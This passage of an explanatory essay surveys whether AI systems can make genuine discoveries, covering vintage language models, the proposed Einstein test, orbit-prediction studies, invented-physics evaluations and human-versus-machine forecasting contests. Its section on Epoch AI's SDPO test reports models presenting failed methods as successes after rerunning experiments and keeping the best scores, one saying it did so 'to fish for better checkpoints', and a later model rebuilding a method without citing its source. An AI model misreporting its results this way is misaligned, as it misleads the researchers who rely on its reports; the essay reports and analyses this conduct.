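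Zahavy thinks the way up is different, because axioms are premises, so nobody can deduce them, and in this case there were hardly any data from which to generalise. Experiments had shown that a body's resistance to being pushed and its response to gravity are equal to within one part in a billion, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century, or less than one degree in 8,000 years. A network changes during training only in response to its errors. A network that had learned to predict the planets' motions with Newton's laws would have had almost no error, so nothing would have pushed it towards a new theory of space and time.

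Einstein instead began by imagining a person falling off a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down. Someone in a sealed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor exactly as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy regards this as a jump that relied on bodily experience, which language models don't have.

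Galileo had found that all bodies fall alike, and it follows deductively that a falling person's keys would float beside them. Einstein's jump was to assume that no experiment, including one with light or clocks, could distinguish falling freely from floating far from any source of gravity. He extended a rule about falling bodies to the whole of physics, which looks very much like generalisation, though an extremely bold one. Observation couldn't have suggested it, because the effect on light is too small to notice. In a box three metres wide that accelerates as fast as things fall on Earth, a beam of light crosses in a hundred-millionth of a second and drops by less than a third of the width of a proton.

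Zahavy anticipates the objection that Einstein was looking for a simpler theory, one that joins inertia and gravity, and that a machine could do the same. He replies that the theory became simpler only at the end. Einstein first had to adopt curved geometry, which made the theory more complicated. A machine trying to compress its data might instead have added a planet like Vulcan and stopped.

That is a good objection to a search that accepts only immediate improvements to its score. Astronomers made the same choice, though, and it was sensible after the discovery of Neptune. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner compares whole theories, so it doesn't have to pass through the complicated ones in between, but nobody can run it. A language model doesn't have to follow an error signal while it reasons, either. It can write down an idea that doesn't yet improve any prediction and use thousands of tokens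 to work out the consequences. It also doesn't need failed predictions to give it a reason to look for a new theory, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which contradicts special relativity's rule that nothing can travel faster than light. Zahavy thinks an AI could have spotted a contradiction of this kind in the literature, but he doubts that it could have found the right axioms to resolve it.

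Zahavy's remedy is to give machines world models, which simulate physical surroundings. A video generator such as Google DeepMind's Veo shows an apple falling because unsupported things usually fall in its training videos. DeepMind's Genie also lets an agent act inside the scene it generates. A successor with consistent physics might let an AI cut a simulated elevator's cable and see what happens. Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences because mathematics has no such world to simulate.

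If the remedy worked, it would weaken the case for a third kind of inference. Developers train world models on recorded data, which is induction, and running a simulation means calculating what follows from its rules, which is deduction. A machine that jumped in this way would have combined these two methods with a better source of material. It could also learn only a limited amount in the elevator. A simulator trained on everyday video would show floating keys, but nothing in that video would lead it to show bent light or slow clocks.

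### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues list a related possible obstacle to superintelligence, the abstraction barrier. People first abstracted concepts such as force and cause from the world, and language models learned those concepts ready-made from text. The models may therefore be able to recombine the concepts at superhuman speed but not add to them. This hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, whose underlying argument is stronger. He holds that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because that takes an agent with experience, who can connect symbols to physical reality.

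To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with its scientific content limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. The model would start without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right about that model, but no one in 1650 could have done it either. It took more than two centuries of work by many people, who built instruments, recorded their findings and taught them to their successors. A fair comparison would let the machine do the same, or ask it for only the next step. If general relativity counts as a new concept, so do some recombinations of existing ideas, because Einstein also relied on a great deal of earlier work. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the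 mathematics of curved spaces half a century earlier, and Max von Laue had supplied the quantity that represents matter and energy in the equations.

AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, is evidence against Lerchner's stronger claim, at least within chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind extracted ideas from it that went beyond ordinary human play. Four top grandmasters got better at solving positions built on these ideas after studying examples. AlphaZero found the ideas without anyone needing to experience chess. However, people had supplied the board, the pieces and the rules, and a physicist starts without the equivalent of these.

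Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the barrier exists. If it does, they suggest, learning through interaction with the world might overcome it. They also point out that new concepts about nature would still need to be tested against nature, and faster chips don't speed up a chemical reaction or the growth of an organism. A machine that had to form its own concepts might therefore advance only as fast as it could run experiments.

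Nobody could run their thought experiment as described, because people before Newton didn't write nearly enough text. A smaller version with a later cutoff date is possible with vintage language models, which developers train only on texts from before a chosen date.

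## Can a model that knows only the past make the next discovery?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on everything people knew up to 1911 to test whether it would arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The cutoff year matters a good deal. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds. A model with a 1911 cutoff could already have in its training data the jump that Zahavy thinks machines can't make. It would still have to find curved geometry and the field equations, which roughly double the predicted bending to 1.7 arcseconds. Examiners could check for this easily, because a model that only repeats the 1911 argument will predict about half the correct bending. To test whether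 a model can make the jump itself, they would need a cutoff before 1907.

### The Einstein test

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a general version for what they call creative and disruptive insights. Someone who read all of human knowledge from before such an insight would not find its central concepts there, and those concepts changed human affairs afterwards. Lucky finds such as penicillin don't count. They prefer physics and mathematics, where experts can check whether a machine's theory is formally equivalent to the human one even if the machine got there by another route. The test has six steps:

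1. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a committee, which looks for built-in hints.
2. The committee picks a discovery. The developers may not tune the system for it.
3. The system trains on a collection of everything available before that discovery, possibly with simulated sights and sounds.
4. The committee gives it the questions that troubled scientists at the time, without suggesting that an answer exists.
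5. The system may ask for experiments. A separate team supplies the results if people of the period could have done the work at a reasonable cost.
6. The run ends when the system offers an answer or gives up.

The fourth step is harder than it looks because a question can give away part of the answer. One of the sample questions for special relativity is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905, and it is itself a prediction of the theory. Even a well-worded question identifies which problem to work on. If physics had 1,000 open puzzles in 1905, pointing to the right one would supply about 10 bits of information and could save years of work on the other 999.

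Formal equivalence is also a weak test of whether a machine has found a new concept. By 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had nearly all the equations of special relativity, but he thought they described the effects of motion through an invisible ether. A machine that completed his work could match Einstein's predictions and still keep the ether and absolute time.

Benrimoh and colleagues think that a pass would strongly indicate that machine superintelligence is possible, and that five or ten passes would be extraordinary. A system that passed could then go on to unsolved problems, including political and medical ones. Without that second stage, the test would provide little evidence of breadth, which superintelligence also requires. They don't treat failure as proof that a system could never become superintelligent, since a machine that needs a lot of text might fail with what was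 available in 1905 but succeed with what is available today.

### Machina Mirabilis and talkie

Michael Hla tried a small version of the test in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900 and gave it four physics problems of the kind that led to quantum theory and relativity. Given the results of famous experiments, the model came close in places, stating that light consists of definite quantities of energy and suggesting that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla concluded that the model was too small for meaningful reasoning but showed glimpses of intuition.

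These near-misses are hard to interpret. Books from before 1900 contain a lot about Newton's theory that light consists of particles, and mechanics textbooks of the period included problems about how hard a man presses on the floor of an accelerating lift. A model could produce both sentences by recombining such passages. Einstein went on to derive consequences, such as how the energy of electrons knocked out of a metal depends on the colour of the light. Such a derivation would be much better evidence than a sentence that sounds right. The choice of examiner matters too, because a modern language model has been trained on the modern theory and may read it into a vague answer.

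*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger vintage model, released in April 2026, with 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. It was the largest vintage model they knew of. They planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

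Talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because general relativity was in its training data. It could take similar tests on later inventions. Its makers suggest Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the xerography patent of 1942.

They have so far reported two simpler experiments. In the first, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising each was to the model, in bits per byte of text. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about 1,000 times less probable. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

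Surprise measures more than a lack of foresight, because part of it must come from names and words that nobody could have guessed, such as the names of politicians who were children in 1930. Much of any short description is also ordinary English, which is equally predictable whatever the event, so the plateau doesn't mean that talkie foresaw the 1990s as well as the 1960s.

The second experiment tested whether vintage models could learn something wholly new. The researchers showed them a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write others. Each model had 100 tries at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, which contain code, but improved slowly and steadily with scale.

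Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. There are several thousand ways to change one character in a program of that length, so a hundred random changes would probably have missed the right one. But plus and minus appear as a pair in any old arithmetic book, so the change was far from random. The model did generalise to an unfamiliar notation, but only by a very small step.

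### Why these failures say little

A vintage model could do badly because it lacks modern knowledge, because its data are poor or because it is small. To separate these causes, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, using the same design and the same amount of compute. Talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. The researchers attribute much of the remaining gap to scanning software that misreads old print and to the different mix of subjects in the training data.

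The twin is also a useful control for the Einstein test. If a modern model with 13 billion parameters can't derive the field equations from the thought experiment of a falling man, even after reading about them, then a vintage model's failure to do so is due to its size.

Talkie is also tiny by current standards. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 2 × 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which Kaplan thinks may be enough to stay at the frontier, is about 5,000 times larger. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that run would need roughly 18 trillion tokens, more than ten times a trillion-token library. Developers could reuse the old text or have vintage models write more, but they can't add enough human writing from 1911 or earlier to fill the gap.

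Adding more old text also raises the risk that later facts leak in. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws, with mistakes. Later facts had clearly got into its training data, for instance through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a catalogue. If a filter let through one token in a million, 260,000 tokens of later text would remain, about as much as two novels, and a single paragraph on curved space could spoil the test.

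Even if no later knowledge leaked into a model's training data, one failure to make a discovery would be weak evidence that the model could never make it. Suppose 1,000 physicists in 1911 could have attempted a new theory of gravity, and one succeeded. A machine with the average chance of success in that group would fail 999 times out of 1,000, so a single failure would barely distinguish it from a machine that could never succeed. Even if it made 3,000 independent attempts, there would be about a 5% chance that they all failed.

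A success would also be hard to interpret. If there is a 1% chance that leaked text gives the machine the answer, and a machine of that ability succeeds 0.1% of the time without a leak, a success is about ten times as likely to come from a leak as from ability. The test is informative only for a system that we expect to pass. By most definitions, a superintelligence should rediscover general relativity fairly reliably, so repeated failures by a very large vintage model with no leaked text would be good evidence that it isn't superintelligent, though nobody has tested such a model.

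### Orbits without gravity

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by simulating the world that a model learns from. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did also learns the law of gravity that Newton discovered.

They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded where each planet was at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in solar systems outside its training data.

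To see what the network had learned, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². A network that had already been using this law should have needed only a few examples. Its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense. In one sample of solar systems, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Five samples gave five different formulas. A comparison model that received the true masses, speeds and positions recovered the correct law every time.

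Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers retrained a network to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong. But the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one, so the network had learned about as much of the board as its training task required.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an understanding of causes. It has since become weaker evidence about induction in general. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the first team's setup of the problem and changed three things.

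Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network therefore had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training it still had only a rough map of space, so it could hardly have calculated a distance. In small experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error fell by about 55% when they doubled the data and rose about two and a half times when they doubled the number of bins. The gains from data slowed at larger sizes. They gave the network ordinary numbers as coordinates instead of adding more data. They also added noise to the training examples, so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. With these changes, it learned to fit ellipses to the planets' paths, as Kepler had.

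The third change turned Kepler into Newton. They let the network see only the last few positions instead of the planet's whole history. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at a steady speed. The network only has to work out the acceleration a, which is due to gravity. It can complete the ellipse without calculating the force if it has a long history of positions. With only two, it has to calculate something equivalent to the force, and Liu and colleagues found representations of it inside the network.

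Training on 20 billion tokens did not produce Newton's law, but a better prior did. This fits the theory of ideal induction and counts against the version of the scaling argument in which more compute is enough for any reasonable design. People supplied the prior, knowing which law they hoped to see. But the assumption that the next moment depends only on the last few is very general and contains nothing about gravity, so a search over network designs could plausibly find it.

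### Physics in invented worlds

Frontier language models have already been trained on modern physics, so asking them to rediscover known laws can't show whether they could have discovered those laws from earlier knowledge. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) instead evaluates them in worlds with different physical laws.

In the simplest world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). The models received twelve observations in everyday language, for example that a block moves at full speed as soon as someone starts to pull it. An object in this world falls only three times as far in three seconds as in one, instead of nine times as far as under our laws. Each model had to find rules that explained the observations, restate them so that someone else could apply them, make numerical predictions for new cases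 and review its own work. The models were not allowed to use words such as "mass" and "acceleration", even in a denial. Each stage ran in a fresh session containing only the written results of earlier stages.

The second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. This theory appears many times in models' training data, nearly always with the comment that it is wrong. In the third, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity lost 1% of its value each second.

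Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at each world. Together they passed 6 of 15 in the first, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. These are the results for F = mv:

| Model | Passed | Right rules and predictions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Lost or distorted a rule when restating it |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Wrote too many or repetitive rules |
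| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Fell back on ordinary physics |

The grading was strict, and a model failed the whole attempt if it failed at any one of finding, restating, applying or organising the rules. If we ignore how neatly the models organised their rules, they passed 9 of 15 attempts, and GPT-5.5 found the unfamiliar law every time. This is induction from observations to a law that contradicts the training data, but Zhang had chosen twelve observations that all pointed to that law, and evidence in nature isn't preselected in this way.

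Decay World showed how strongly old knowledge can interfere. The models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong by using a relation from ordinary physics. For example, if a pendulum's top speed has dropped to 55% of its starting value after a minute, the height of its swing would be down to 30% in our world, because height is proportional to the square of that speed. In Decay World, the height loses 1% a second, just as the speed does, so it is also at 55%.

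Reviewing their own work didn't help the models much. In at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained a mistake, the model reported none. A discoverer has to notice when they have fallen back on familiar rules, so this weakness may matter more than the pass rates.

The grading also introduces some doubt. A Claude model and a GPT model judged every answer, and a person settled their disagreements in any world where these exceeded 25%. Zhang found that judges that were reliable in one world weren't necessarily reliable in another. Gemini, which did worst in the first world, was the only model tested that had no judge from its own family. That may have counted against it, though its main error, using F = ma where it didn't apply, is easy to recognise. Newer models have since overtaken all three that were tested.

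### Rediscovering a training method

A recent discovery that a model hasn't read about allows an even cleaner test, because the test needs neither old text nor an invented world. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

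On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training times it achieved only 15%. It also seems to have borrowed from methods Sol already knew. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models presented their work as a success, but they had rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores, which makes even a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning shows they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained).

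Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and stopped after several experiments with poor results. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when given the paper.

So failing to think of the idea was only part of the failure. Scientists who run an Einstein test should include the same control by giving one copy of the machine the historical answer. If that copy can't turn the equivalence principle into a working theory, the other copy's failure is no evidence that machines can't think of the principle themselves.

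Other experiments in AI research support the same conclusion. *ResearchGym* (2026) took published papers, removed their central method and asked an agent based on GPT-5 to improve on the older methods that remained. The agent succeeded in only 1 of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the human solution.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more open task. A Princeton team gave agents the main questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Some of the agents' proposed directions impressed them, but the agents soon dropped these on the basis of poor or artificial data. In both cases the agents stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging and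 may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample.

These results are surprising given the mathematical proofs of the same autumn, since SDPO is a far more modest achievement than proving the Riemann hypothesis. The most likely reason is that mathematics provides faster and more reliable feedback. A proof assistant can reject a wrong step in seconds, whereas a machine learning experiment may take hours and return a number that is partly noise. Physics experiments are usually slower still. Owen and Bye also note that the models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

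### What might be missing

Researchers disagree about what a machine would need to go further. Zahavy thinks it would need something like bodily experience, and getting past Lerchner's abstraction barrier would require an agent that has experiences. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, a 2026 paper by the physicists Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, argues that machines mainly lack judgment.

They sort discoveries in physics into three groups: new solutions and predictions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AI has produced many of the first kind, such as AlphaFold's protein structures, and some of the second, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter. They know of no AI discoveries of the third kind, in which they include general relativity. They also see AI moving away from such discoveries. Early programs searched data for explicit equations, while the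 most successful recent ones make excellent predictions without producing equations, much as ancient astronomers could forecast eclipses without knowing about gravity.

Shalyt and colleagues think machines are creative enough, since a program can generate millions of new ideas. They consider it much rarer to have a researcher's sense of which strange idea deserves years of work. People hardly ever write that judgment down, so models have little to learn it from. Training may even discourage it, because it rewards answers that look sensible to most experts, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong at first. The Princeton agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day, while Einstein worked on relativity for a decade.

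That comparison supports their diagnosis, but lack of persistence may be easier to fix than lack of a body. Developers can reward a model for staying with a problem and run thousands of copies that each pursue a different unpopular idea. Choosing among the results would still take judgment, which reinforcement learning could teach only where somebody can tell good results from bad.

Their classification also sets such a high bar for the third group that the Standard Model of particle physics, one of the most successful theories ever, falls in the second. A machine that regularly produced theories of that quality would outperform almost every physicist without reaching the third group. Nothing AI has done in physics comes close to that yet.

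They suggest both kinds of test, invented worlds and historical cutoffs, partly to find out whether the machines are the obstacle. If a machine could rediscover general relativity from what had been published by 1911 but couldn't find its successor from what has been published today, the remaining laws might be too complicated or too hard to test. Einstein could check his theory against the known drift of Mercury's orbit the month he completed it. To observe the effects of quantum gravity directly, physicists would probably need particle collisions about 10¹⁵ times as energetic as those in the Large Hadron Collider.

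## How well do machines forecast real events?

Forecasts of elections or oil prices can be checked within weeks, while a new theory of gravity may take decades to confirm. Forecasting contests between people and machines therefore directly test the claim that a system that learns from past data can't anticipate the future. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so the answers can't have leaked into a model's training data.

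### How to score a forecast

Forecasters in these contests give probabilities. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people answer three questions:

| Question | Outcome | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
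|---|---|---|---|
| Will the government lose the election? | Yes (1) | 80%, penalty 0.04 | 100%, penalty 0 |
| Will oil pass $100? | No (0) | 30%, penalty 0.09 | 0%, penalty 0 |
| Will the outbreak spread? | No (0) | 10%, penalty 0.01 | 70%, penalty 0.49 |
| Brier score | | 0.047 | 0.163 |

The second forecaster was certain and right twice, but was penalized on the third question. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence also worsens the score on average. A person who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

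The forecasting platform Metaculus instead scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that this heavily penalizes confident errors. A wrong forecast scores −4.6 at 99% confidence and −6.9 at 99.9%, whereas the Brier penalty is close to 1 for both. To compare forecasters, Metaculus takes the difference between their log scores and multiplies it by 100.

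### The contests of 2026

On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants. No AI had won it before. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on a certain ship. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, and beat four start-ups that together had raised more than $15 million. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots had come 37th out of 551 a year earlier.

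These bots are language models that search the news and reason about what they find, so their knowledge base grows until they answer. One bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. These examples come from Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The forecaster who gives them works with Preseen, the start-up that built the bot, but still calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results". The Cup is open to anyone, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world.

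Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters face the ten best bots. It combines each group's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
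|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027, and within months the two were already statistically indistinguishable.

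The best individual forecasters in the summer were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, although in the spring nine of them had placed in the top ten. Adding more bots to a team stopped helping beyond a point, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. This is weak evidence against the idea that millions of copies could make up for the limits of one system, since these bots varied widely in quality and were not copies of the best one.

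A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares machines with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its human baseline is getting old and plans to collect new forecasts.

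Good Judgment's other objection, which matters more here, is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are shown the current market price. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it was mostly copying the market. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that copies good forecasts is useful, but its score doesn't show that it can predict events by itself. FutureEval is better evidence because its bots couldn't see their opponents' forecasts.

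These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that inductive systems can't anticipate the future at all. They don't solve Hume's problem of induction, since a forecaster's record covers only the past, but professional forecasters have no better evidence to offer.

### Hurricanes

Conventional weather models calculate the atmosphere's next state from the equations of physics. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones instead learned to predict it by training on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. According to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are as reliable as older models' two-day forecasts. It can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip and generates 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

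DeepMind's model also did well on storms that formed after it was built. In a preliminary analysis of 13 storms in 2025, its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles (306 km), compared with 360 (667 km) for the main US physics-based model (Jacobs 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). In the 2026 season up to early September, its track forecasts were more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific (Lowry 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

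Deduction contributed to this success. Weather models of this type usually learn from reconstructions of past weather, in which physical equations fill the gaps between measurements. Each new hurricane also differs from earlier ones only in its details, because air and water obey the same laws. The model shows that induction can predict unfamiliar events even in a very complicated system if the rules stay the same, but not that it can do so when the rules change.

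Chaos limits how far ahead people or machines can forecast the weather. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until, after about 15 days, a forecast is no better than chance. If errors doubled every two days, measurements ten times as precise would extend the useful forecast by less than a week. A more intelligent system couldn't remove this limit, though it might get much closer to it than people have.

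### What the contests leave out

People write the questions in all these contests. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) asks for questions with an objective answer by the end of the year and a source that settles it. Whoever wrote the hantavirus question had already noticed the outbreak and thought of a way it might spread. The bots only had to estimate how likely that was. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* argues that forecasting is good at evaluating hypotheses but doesn't generate them. The two meanings of abduction differ in the same way. Toby Shevlane, who co-founded the forecasting start-up Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now write their own questions. To test whether these models can spot what matters, someone would have to collect their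 questions now and check years later which ones mattered.

The scoring also does little to reward foresight about rare events. Suppose a forecaster considers twenty possible upheavals, each with a 5% chance, and one of them happens. Answering 5% every time earns a Brier score of 0.0475, and answering 0% every time earns 0.05, which is hardly worse. Metaculus's log score penalises the dismissal more clearly. The lowest forecast it permits is 0.1%, and giving that for all twenty scores almost 15 points lower per question, on average, than answering 5%. But neither rule can penalise a forecaster for missing an upheaval that nobody put on the list.

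Most machine forecasts cover only a few months, which favours predicting little change. Metaculus prompts its own bots with the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. An arrangement with a 3% chance of ending each month has only an 11% chance of ending during a four-month contest, but a 97% chance of ending within ten years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that habits suited to short questions may mislead forecasters about distant ones. Machines haven't been forecasting for long enough to show whether they have this problem more than people do.

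Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve any of the Millennium Prize problems that year. OpenAI's model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. A single miss doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong to say 5%, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They relied on historical frequencies in a field whose pace was changing.

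A planner also needs to answer "what if" questions, such as how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths. In a test about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there are now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Real events can't be replayed this way, so a forecaster with an excellent record may still give poor advice about which decision to make.

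### Popper and the wheel

An argument in Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) would apply even to a forecasting contest with century-long horizons. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries, because nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, that person has to describe a wheel, and by doing so has already invented it.

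Popper applied the argument to every predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine". If a computer could work out at noon what it would discover at six, it would already have made the discovery at noon.

Forecasting also covers less than it seems to, because a forecaster can estimate whether a discovery will come without knowing what it is. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing fifty years of failed vaccines and the more than 200 viruses that cause colds. It could give that estimate without designing a successful vaccine, though nobody can check the estimate for many years. Such forecasts are possible only for discoveries whose effects someone can already describe, and in 1850, for example, nobody could have asked when doctors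 would first edit a gene.

Popper's limit applies to a predictor's own future knowledge, so one predictor could still foresee what another will learn. A teacher, for example, can often predict what a pupil will work out next week. A machine far ahead of human science could not predict its own next idea, but it could predict many human discoveries because it would already have made them. It could also start working out their consequences.

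### Screwdrivers and swim bladders

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman base their argument on the uses of things rather than on discoveries. Kauffman's example is often a screwdriver, which can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its uses depend on what else is around and what somebody wants, so nobody can list them all, or deduce its use as a spear from its use in opening paint. Kauffman finds the same pattern in evolution. Some fish have a swim bladder, a sac of gas that keeps them from sinking. Once it existed, a worm or bacterium could live in it. The bladder hadn't evolved for that purpose, and no biologist could have listed all such niches in advance.

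The three authors think organisms can find such uses and algorithms can't, because organisms have to keep themselves alive, so things in their surroundings matter to them.

But an algorithm can reach a use that nobody has listed. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty words, including a description of the fishing spear. Searching for the useful strings is hard, but people face the same problem. They can't list all the uses of a screwdriver either, and they find them one at a time.

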